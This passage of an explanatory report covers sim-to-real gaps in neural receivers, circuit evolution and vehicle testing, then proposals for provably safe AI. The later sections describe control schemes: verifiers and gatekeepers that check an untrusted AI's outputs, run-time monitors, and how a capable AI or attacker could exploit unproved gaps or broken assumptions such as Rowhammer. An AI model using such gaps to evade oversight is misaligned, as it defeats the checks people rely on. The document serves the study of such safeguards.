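For receivers, the gap can be much smaller. *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (Luostari, Korpi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from eight sites and tested on an industrial area quite unlike the others. A neural receiver trained only in simulation got 99% of the raw bits right with a signal 2.3 decibels weaker than a simple conventional receiver needed. Training on real signals instead, from the seven other sites, gained only another 0.1 decibels. Further training on 1,000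 measurements from the industrial site brought the total gain over simulation to 0.6 decibels, equivalent to about 15% more transmitting power.

A likely reason is that each transmission includes *pilots*, symbols whose values the receiver has in advance. The receiver can use them to measure how the surroundings have distorted the signal, even if those surroundings differ from the simulated ones, whereas a modulation classifier has no known symbols to compare against.

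Pilot signals weren't enough in the live test that Chen, Yao and colleagues describe in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a … Neural Receiver* (2026). They scanned a corridor with radar, built a three-dimensional model of it and ray-traced about 29,000 examples of how signals travel through it. At one position around the corner from the base station, a neural receiver trained on these examples achieved 16.2 megabits a second, compared with 4.1 for a conventional receiver and 2.4 for a neural receiver trained on generic channel models.

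Simulating the right place helped a great deal, but the generic models may not have caused the poor result. The receiver trained on them also lost to the conventional one, by 9.5 to 15.5, when it had a clear line of sight to the base station. The corridor's echoes should matter less there, so something else may have held it back. Data rates can also exaggerate small differences, because a receiver either decodes a whole block of data or loses it, and near the limit a fraction of a decibel can determine which.

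Researchers compare receivers by data rates or bit errors partly because nobody knows the true channel behind a real recording. *Input-Correlated Supervision Noise Limits the Benefits of OTA Training for Learned Receivers* (2026) points out that researchers could only check a receiver's channel estimate against another noisy estimate.

Comparing ray tracing with measurements helps to locate the errors. In *Calibrating the Digital Twin Channel*, Tarafder, Oyekola and colleagues (2026) studied the *delay spread* of a 95 GHz laboratory link, a measure of how widely a signal's echoes are spread out in time. The simulated delay spread hardly varied, because the simulated room never changed. The real room didn't change either, but the measured delay spread varied widely, which Tarafder and colleagues attribute to the equipment, including its unsteady oscillators and sampling clocks. Even after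 they had added some imperfections to the simulation, the difference between the simulated and measured distributions was 0.86, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A neural network trained to correct the simulated signals reduced the difference to 0.05. All the measurements came from one set of equipment, so other radios might need their own correction.

In *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) fed measured and ray-traced channels through an emulator into the same live 5G equipment, so that only the channel differed. In their small laboratory, the errors were large near the cupboards and under the table. The model of the room treated the cupboards' thin wood as standard wood and left out the table's metal legs. The error was also large 35 centimetres in front of the antenna, where the ray tracer's description of the antenna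 becomes inaccurate. These explanations are plausible, but Rauf and colleagues didn't correct the materials and repeat the test.

Simulated radar can be good enough when engineers know the target well. In 2021, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained neural networks only on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, and the networks recognised more than 95% of the measured images. The simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, which wouldn't be possible for an unfamiliar target.

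Speed is a smaller problem for sonar, because a sound signal 100 kHz wide needs only a thousandth as many samples as the radio signal above. The difficulty is modelling the sea, because sound bends as its speed changes with temperature, salt and depth, and nobody measures these along the whole path.

### Circuits that relied on their surroundings

Sometimes a system works only because of physics that a simulator would leave out. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, testing every candidate on a real reconfigurable chip. The circuit could use 100 logic cells but no clock, even though one cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts about 20,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell. After two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

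Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these were not connected to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours, which a program that simulates only logic leaves out. The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but it faltered when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution produced a circuit that worked there.

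Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The evolved radio and its implications for modelling the evolution of novel sensors*, describe a similar search for oscillators made from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the scoring also rewarded any strong output. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators at the target of 25 kHz. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating stably, apparently by using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

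Some of the real oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. Bird and Layzell report that simulated versions failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance that the researchers expected in the real circuits. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with an oscilloscope attached, and a simulation succeeded once it included the oscilloscope as a resistor. People can add such an effect to a simulator after somebody has discovered it, but few would think to include a nearby soldering iron beforehand.

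These experiments are weak evidence about a neural receiver in a phone network. That receiver is a program running on digital chips. Chipmakers design these chips so that stray electrical effects don't change the results, and the program should behave almost identically on another chip of the same type. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolved hardware hasn't found mainstream use, although engineers now use the small differences between chips to identify them.

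The experiments are more relevant to training on real equipment, because a learned system can depend on that equipment too. Luostari and colleagues caution that their receivers may have learned the faults of the radios, which were the same at every site. Joly and colleagues used one of their four receivers only for testing, to make sure the network had never encountered that receiver's faults.

A logic simulator would probably have shown Thompson's circuit failing, even though it worked on his bench. But the bench test did not show that the circuit would work in a warmer room. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would serve the same purpose as randomly varying the inputs in a simulator.

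## How can many simulated tests and a few real ones be combined?

Developers can run many simulated tests but only a few real ones. Statistical methods for combining the two work well for estimating averages, such as the distance a car usually keeps from other vehicles. They help much less with rare failures, because the number of real tests still limits how accurate the estimate can be.

### How much a clean record proves

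If a system fails each independent real test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, 100 tests without a failure show only that the system probably fails less than 3% of the time. With one failure in n tests, the bound is about 4.7/n.

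Human drivers set a demanding standard, with about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, for a fleet that has no fatal crashes. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They called driving that far before release "an impossible proposition", because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years.

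Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they cover millions more each week. It had to put the cars into service to reach that distance. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would only just have driven far enough to show that it does better than human drivers, and a single fatal crash would raise the distance needed to about 395 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

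The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same streets. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Such a small count is strongly affected by chance, but Waymo's true rate is still very probably below 15% of the human rate.

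These figures pool many versions of the software. If one version drives 20 million miles without a death before the next replaces it, its own record shows only that it causes fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than ten times the human rate. Relying on the pooled record means assuming that updates rarely make the car more dangerous. Outsiders often can't do the calculation for other companies. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, notes that other operators publish few or no mileage figures and that no national rule requires them to.

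Aviation software has to meet a much stricter standard. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software that is allowed to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, it would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which would take about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if nothing is known about a system except that it has run for a time x without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is about x/(x + t). After a year without failure, the chance of another is therefore only about 50%.

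### Finding rare failures faster

Simulation can cover more cases than any fleet of vehicles, but a failure that occurs once in ten million cases still takes a lot of computation to find. *Importance sampling* runs dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. If a case x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, a failure in that case counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

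In the braking test described earlier, the car fails when tyre grip is below 0.55, which happens in about 3 in ten million runs. Measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the program draws grip from a bell curve centred on 0.55 instead of the real average of 0.8, half of the runs fail, and about 570 runs are enough.

Importance sampling can mislead a tester who doesn't know where the failures are. A program that concentrates on slippery roads will rarely test dry roads where low sun hides a pedestrian. Its estimate will look precise but leave those failures out.

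*Splitting* needs less knowledge, only a measure of how close a run has come to failure. The program starts many runs and keeps those in which the car comes within, say, ten metres of a pedestrian. It copies these, continues each copy with different random behaviour, keeps those that come within five metres, and so on. If a tenth of the runs get through each of seven stages, the failure rate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. In the ideal case, estimating this rate to within 10% takes about 44,000 runs, compared with a billion ordinary runs. Splitting doesn't help with failures that happen without warning, such as a sensor suddenly cutting out.

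An *adaptive search* uses each result to choose the next test. This is a good way to find faults to fix, but the share of tests that fail doesn't show how often the system would fail in use. In Sorokin and colleagues' detailed searches of the cut-in scenario, about four in ten tests failed, which doesn't mean that the car crashes in four out of ten such encounters.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published the best-known result for automated cars. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but make dangerous moves at critical moments, and weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. The training skipped the long uneventful stretches between those moments. The team then drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic, and reported that the method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. *Adaptive Safety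 Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) reports a tenfold speedup over an earlier method from Feng's group. The newer method uses simple models of automated cars to predict the results, so the estimate depends less on which cases the program happens to draw.

All of these methods only reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate in the simulator. If tyre grip varies 10% more in reality than in the simulator, the true failure rate in the braking test is about nine times the simulated rate, yet 570 well-chosen runs will still give an estimate of 3 in ten million, as would 350 million ordinary runs. Feng's crash rates likewise depend on how often real drivers make each dangerous move. If they cut in twice as often as in the traffic data, the true rate of cut-in crashes will be about twice the estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues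 (2025) similarly note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the guarantees of importance sampling for self-driving cars can be biased because the real mix of conditions is hard to model.

### Correcting the simulator with matched tests

To correct the simulator's errors, a tester can run some cases both in simulation and in reality. Let F be the real result in a case and G the simulated one. With n matched cases and k further cases that are only simulated, the estimate is

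(average of G over the k simulated cases) + (average of F − G over the n matched cases).

Suppose a car keeps an average of 4.0 metres from pedestrians in 10,000 simulated cases, and in 100 cases run both in simulation and in reality, the real distance is on average 0.6 metres shorter than the simulated one. The estimated real average is then 3.4 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out, however large.

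Errors that vary from case to case add uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is

Var(F − G)/n + Var(G)/k,

and the second term becomes negligible when simulated runs are plentiful. If real and simulated results vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ, the first term equals 2(1 − ρ)·Var(F)/n. Real tests alone would give Var(F)/n. The correction therefore makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator whenever ρ is below 0.5.

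Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this problem by multiplying every simulated result by a weight β. The best weight is k/(k + n) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which shrinks to zero if the simulator has no predictive value. The variance is then

(1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) · Var(F)/n.

With 100 real tests, a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited simulated runs, the estimate is as precise as one from 100/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 278 real tests. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only as precise as one from 100/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 110 real tests.

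| Correlation | Unweighted, unlimited simulation | Best weight, unlimited simulation | Best weight, 1,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 | 239 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,026 | 557 |

The table gives the number of real tests needed to reach the same precision without a simulator. A simulator must be very good to replace most of the real tests, and running a mediocre one for longer hardly helps.

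In pass-or-fail tests where failures are rare and about equally common in simulation and reality, the correlation ρ is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in the matching simulation. Failures caused by something the simulator omits occur in both only by coincidence. The small model car described earlier is an extreme case, because its modular software failed half of its real runs on the hard course but none of the simulated ones. Since the simulated results never varied, they couldn't be correlated with the real ones, and a thousand more like them would not have improved the estimate.

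Fixing faults can lower the correlation further. Suppose a car has 100 kinds of failure, all equally common, and the simulator reproduces 80 of them. The correlation is then about 0.8. Developers find those 80 in simulation and fix them, which makes the car much safer. The simulator reproduces none of the remaining 20, so the correlation falls to about zero and the simulator can no longer help to measure how safe the car is.

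The 3/n rule also applies to paired tests. If simulation and reality agree on pass or fail in all of n matched cases, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 cases without a disagreement, up to 3% of simulated passes might be false. To show that false passes lead to less than one death per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million matched miles, as far as the car would have to drive without a simulator.

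### How many real tests this saves

Published results agree with the formula that the savings depend on the correlation. *Sim2Val*, by Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, compared real drives with copies in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For driving through intersections, they used 138 matched cases and 781 simulated ones to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. The combined estimate had 82.9% less variance than an estimate from the real drives alone, and matching it without simulation would have taken 807 real cases. Results were similar for how well the car kept to the middle of its lane. But both measures vary smoothly and are easy to reproduce when the simulated car follows nearly the same path as the real one. The study did not try to estimate crash rates.

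The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot told to walk at a given speed. The correlation between its real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 real tests to train a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 tests could no longer count towards the estimate, so the net reduction in variance was only about 6%.

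Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up toy food and other small objects. They first trained its software only to put a tomato on a plate, then estimated how well it would handle about 120 different objects. They used 60 pairs of matched real and simulated tests, whose scores had a correlation of 0.72, and 700 more simulated tests. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 using the real tests alone. The combined method therefore needed about a quarter fewer real tests to reach the same precision.

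The formula with the best weight predicts that the 60 tests would be worth about 115, instead of about 80. The figure was lower partly because Badithela and colleagues used unweighted differences and a stricter kind of interval, which is valid even for small samples. The extra caution seems justified. When they used one simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers, intervals from the weighted method could miss the true average more often than they should, and adding simulated runs could make this worse.

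Tests of the same arm with different software, a general-purpose model called π0, show that the correlation doesn't depend on the simulator alone. When the object could start in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved about 20% of the real tests. When the researchers left out the hardest position but kept the same robot and simulator, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator evidently reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A high correlation over a wide mix of cases therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy within the narrow group that a tester may care about most.

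Exact matches aren't always available, for example if the real data come from an older version of the software or another city. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on all such data to predict the real result, then corrects the network's average error using real tests of the current system. In driving and robot-arm experiments, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so 100 real tests can give about the same precision as 162. The network can learn from biased data without biasing the estimate, provided that the real tests used for the correction weren't used to train it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a similar combination for robot arms, with a few matched tests in reconstructed scenes and many more in simulation alone.

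### Choosing which real tests to run

Random sampling works well for estimating an average, but a simulator can be wrong about situations that the system never enters. In *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study this problem using a programme that sends vans to offer HIV tests. A simulator fitted to past clinic data predicts how many new cases each district will yield. If its prediction for a district is too low, the planners may send no vans there, so they collect no data from the district and never discover the mistake.

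Parikh and colleagues divide the potential gain from experiments into two parts. The first comes from better choices in situations the system already meets, and ordinary use will eventually provide the information needed to make them. The second comes from situations the system never reaches, and they prove that ordinary use may never reveal this gain. In their example, the simulator is accurate for every step of a long route but sets the reward at the end too low, so the system never goes there. Similarly, if a self-driving car's simulator exaggerated the danger of a certain kind of junction, its route planner could always avoid such junctions, and the car would never gather the evidence to correct the estimated risk.

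They also ask which errors real experiments can correct. Past data can mislead if people acted on something the data don't record. For example, human drivers overtake when they judge it safe, often from cues such as another driver's glance. A simulator fitted to their recordings may make overtaking look safe when no human would have tried it. Overtaking at random times on a closed track would expose this error. The rest of the error comes from fitting with too little data or from equations of the wrong form. More trials can't remove it unless engineers also refit or rewrite the simulator.

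Parikh and colleagues propose using the simulator to find which uncertain quantities most affect the result, then running real trials on those. Their case studies are HIV testing and vending machine restocking. The method seems to apply to vehicles too, although randomised trials are much harder to run with cars in traffic than with vending machines.

### Bounding the gap itself

An average correction gives little information about the worst cases. To account for those, engineers can measure the largest difference between matched real and simulated runs and check that the system would stay safe with an error of that size. If none of n randomly chosen real runs differs from its simulation by more than 20 centimetres, engineers can be 95% confident that at most 3/n of future runs will differ by more than that, which is 1% for 300 runs.

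*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between the simulator and real robots, adds that much uncertainty to the simulator, and tests the controllers there. Afterwards, a four-legged robot succeeded in all of its first 10 real runs, and a set of small wheeled robots succeeded in all of their first 40. Those results alone would be compatible with failure rates of up to 26% and 7%, respectively, so most of the confidence in the controllers has to come from the measured gap.

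A bound of this kind covers a random future run, but a controller may steer the system towards states where the gap is large. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore bounds the gap at every state and control input, with a stated probability. This requires a limit on how fast the gap can change between measured points. Suppose a car's simulated acceleration is wrong by at most 0.2 metres per second squared at every speed measured, the error changes by at most 0.05 for each km/h, and no speed is more than 2 km/h from a measured one. The error is then at most 0.3 at any speed. However, grip can change abruptly at the edge of an icy patch, and no such limit holds there. The number of measurements also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten values each for speed, steering, braking, load, slope and tyre wear make a million combinations.

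Another approach is to base the guarantee only on real data. In the method described in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a system learns in simulation, but each update must pass a statistical test on real data before it goes into use. Testers who check an ordinary 95% bound after every new result, and stop as soon as it looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The method's bound remains valid however often they check. A poor simulator increases the amount of real data the test needs but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee concerns average cost over a run, so ensuring that the rate of a very rare event stays below a very low limit would still take a great deal of real data.

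### When future cases differ from the tested ones

All of these calculations assume that the tested cases are a fair sample of those the system will meet. *Sim2Val* (Luo et al.) acknowledges that this is often untrue, because developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous cases. If developers know how common each kind of case is in reality, they can correct for this with weights, much as in importance sampling, but they can't do so for kinds of cases they never tested.

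Waymo's record has gaps of this sort. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, and Waymo says the cities it includes get no appreciable snow. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 100,000 in good weather and one in 1,000 in snow, and then moves to a city where 2% of trips are snowy. Its overall failure rate triples. Data from the old cities would not have predicted this, even with unlimited miles and a simulation that matched reality perfectly.

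Badithela and colleagues faced a smaller version of the problem. In theory, the simulated and real objects should come from the same population, but no large collection of real objects with matching computer models existed. They instead took about 2,100 simulated objects from a public library and removed those unlike anything in their real set. Their guarantee holds only to the extent that the two sets are alike.

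The tests also have to be independent. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a thousand cars that meet dark traffic lights during the same power cut provide much less evidence than a thousand separate incidents. If failures tend to cluster like this, n in the 3/n rule should be closer to the number of separate events than to the number of cars.

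## Can safety be proved without an exact simulation?

Nobody can run a flight controller for three billion hours to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A mathematical proof could in principle replace that testing, because it covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases no tester has thought of. But a proof about a physical system relies on a description of the world that is inexact for the same reasons a simulator is. Researchers disagree about how much such a proof is worth.

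*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety guarantees from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, for instance if each output has to pass the verifier before it takes effect.

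The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers everything relevant to the specification and, where details are uncertain, allows too many possibilities rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of a safety proof, including the verifier and the world model, by how much safety they would provide. Their verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2 and strong guarantees beginning at level 8. Their world model scale runs from 0 to 5, with a learned black-box simulator at level 1.

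### A proved stopping distance

Suppose the specification for an emergency brake is that the car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The world model consists of two assumptions: the brakes grip within 0.2 seconds, and from then on they slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared. If the car's initial speed is v, its speed t seconds after the brakes grip is at most v − 6t. It therefore stops within v/6 seconds, and its total stopping distance is

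d ≤ 0.2v + v²/12.

At 50 km/h, that is 18.9 metres. A controller meets the specification if it never drives faster than this formula allows for the clear road ahead. The proof doesn't require a tyre simulation, because it holds however the braking force varies, as long as the force stays above the minimum.

On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 1 metre per second squared. The car then needs 99 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle 18.9 metres away at about 46 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions is false on ice.

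An engineer could assume the weaker braking everywhere, but then the car could drive at only 21 km/h with 18.9 metres of clear road ahead, even on a dry summer day. Cautious assumptions about people would also slow the car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each one. If a pedestrian might run at 3 metres per second in any direction, he could cover 7.5 metres while the car stops from 50 km/h, so the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

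### The stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities at or above the human level). They want secure hardware to stop a DNA synthesiser from making a sequence, a drone from taking off or a data-centre chip from running a program unless the hardware receives a proof of safety. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and its proof, provided that it can't alter the checker.

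Their argument that there is no other way relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, if a statement holds in every possible world that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the violation may occur only in a possible world that differs from the real one. The assumptions in the braking example allow weak brakes, so nobody can prove from them that the car stops within 15 metres from 50 km/h. A real car whose brakes always slow it at 8 metres per second squared would still stop within that distance. The argument works for a computer if the axioms describe its every state, but not for a physical system that they describe only loosely.

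### From the lander's software to the landing

Critics object first that proofs concern symbols and not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not malfunction because of bugs. No proof covered the landing itself, or even the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the critics attribute roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By those estimates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

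An older version of this objection concerns physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof would stay relevant once physicists revised their theories. Omohundro replies that known physics correctly predicts every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. He is probably right that new physics won't make a car's brakes fail. But engineers measure tyre grip rather than deriving it from particle physics, and their measurements may not cover the conditions a car meets.

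The critics also object that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. They argue that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, yet even the most complete simulations of a bacterium leave out its atoms. For a chatbot that might mislead people, it isn't even clear whose minds the model should include.

An exact simulation would also need a starting state that no one could measure. In 2024, scientists published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

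The critics also ask how a buyer would know that a proof applies to a particular machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. The sensors could protect a machine after it leaves the factory, but inspectors would still have to check that the factory built it as designed.

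### Bounds in place of predictions

Omohundro answers the objection about complexity by pointing out that a proof often needs only a limit on a system's behaviour. His example is a weight on a frictionless spring. Its total energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant, so its distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k), however long it moves. Similarly, a pendulum released from rest 20 centimetres above its lowest point can never swing faster than about 2 metres per second. Friction only lowers that speed. Energy also limits a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from another, although its motion can be chaotic. The limit fails if someone pushes the pendulum.

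For more complicated systems, a program can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If a car's speed v is between 13 and 14 metres per second and its deceleration a is between 6 and 9 metres per second squared, the formula v²/(2a) gives a braking distance between 9.4 and 16.3 metres. The calculated ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x is between 0 and 1, the simplest method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. Better methods keep track of how quantities depend on each other or split the range into smaller pieces.

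Bounds work well in place of an exact simulation for brakes and pendulums, where engineers know which quantities limit the motion, but nobody knows a comparable quantity for a virus in a human body.

Defenders also say that the critics attack broader properties than the proposals require. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body, although it would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list. But the critics' objection does apply to two broader proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to release only designs that are provably safe for humans.

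### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

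Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to account for a model that may be wrong. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%. A guarantee of at most one failure per billion hours would need an ε of about 3 in 10¹⁴. To support that figure only by running the system without a mismatch, engineers would again need three billion hours.

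Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the proof leaves a hard empirical question, but that question may be easier to answer than the original one. Engineers can measure braking on a test track without running the AI. Updated driving software needs a new proof, but the brake measurements remain valid. Results from road tests of the whole car don't carry over to the new version as easily.

Making proofs easier to produce won't by itself settle whether safety can be proved without an exact simulation. The Navier–Stokes results show that AI systems have become extremely good at proving theorems. They also illustrate the critics' point, because they hold for the equations and not for a real liquid.

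### Detecting that the model no longer fits

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model's assumptions while the system runs. If a *run-time monitor* detects that an assumption no longer holds, it hands control to a simpler backup system. Turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup provides fewer guarantees than the main system, but those guarantees depend on fewer assumptions about the surroundings.

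For the emergency brake, a monitor could compare wheel speed with the car's speed to detect slipping, and the backup could assume icy roads and limit the car to 21 km/h. But slowing from 50 to 21 km/h on ice takes about 79 metres. If the first sign of ice is a skid in front of a pedestrian, the switch to the backup comes too late. A monitor that also reacts to temperatures near freezing would give earlier warning, but the car would often drive slowly on roads that turn out to be dry.

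A guarantee can also cover a short period and be renewed repeatedly. A car that always has a proven way to stop within the next few seconds doesn't need a forecast of the next hour, so small errors in the forecast have little time to grow. An aircraft is harder to protect this way because it can't stop in mid-air.

A monitor can miss a broken assumption that it doesn't measure, and an attacker will look for one. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there. Omohundro proposes including the chip's electrical behaviour in the proof, but an attacker may then find a weakness in the proof's description of that behaviour too.

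### How far can anyone verify a learned controller?

The braking proof covers a simple rule, but many modern controllers are neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Researchers have had more success with much smaller networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 neurons each. Such proofs can fail in practice because computers round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later found that, because of rounding, some inputs violated properties that verifiers had certified.

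In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the updated plan of a British research programme that she directs, Nora Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She considers *neural certificates* a promising alternative. A certificate is a function that measures how close a system is to trouble, together with evidence that the controller keeps the function's value low. An AI can learn the function, and a small trusted program checks the certificate.

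For example, suppose a network steers a car so that each step reduces the car's distance from the middle of the lane by at least 20%, while gusts add at most 10 centimetres per step. A car that starts within 50 centimetres of the middle stays within 50 centimetres, because 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50. The distance is the certificate, and the checker only has to confirm the 20% reduction for every position in that range.

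Certificates can also put an upper bound on the probability that a system ever becomes unsafe. If a function of the system's state is never negative and its expected value never increases from one step to the next, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most its starting value divided by c. If the function starts at 1 and is at least a million in every unsafe state, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most one in a million.

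These methods suit controllers whose inputs are a few speeds, angles and distances. Nobody has a mathematical definition of every camera image that contains a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole car instead of for its image recognition. That specification is easy to write, but the proof still has to assume that the car detects pedestrians in time, and the evidence for that assumption comes from tests.

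### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other systems against a world model. ARIA planned to show that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field, and sought partners in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

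By late November 2025, the agency had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann says the agency also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She now runs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

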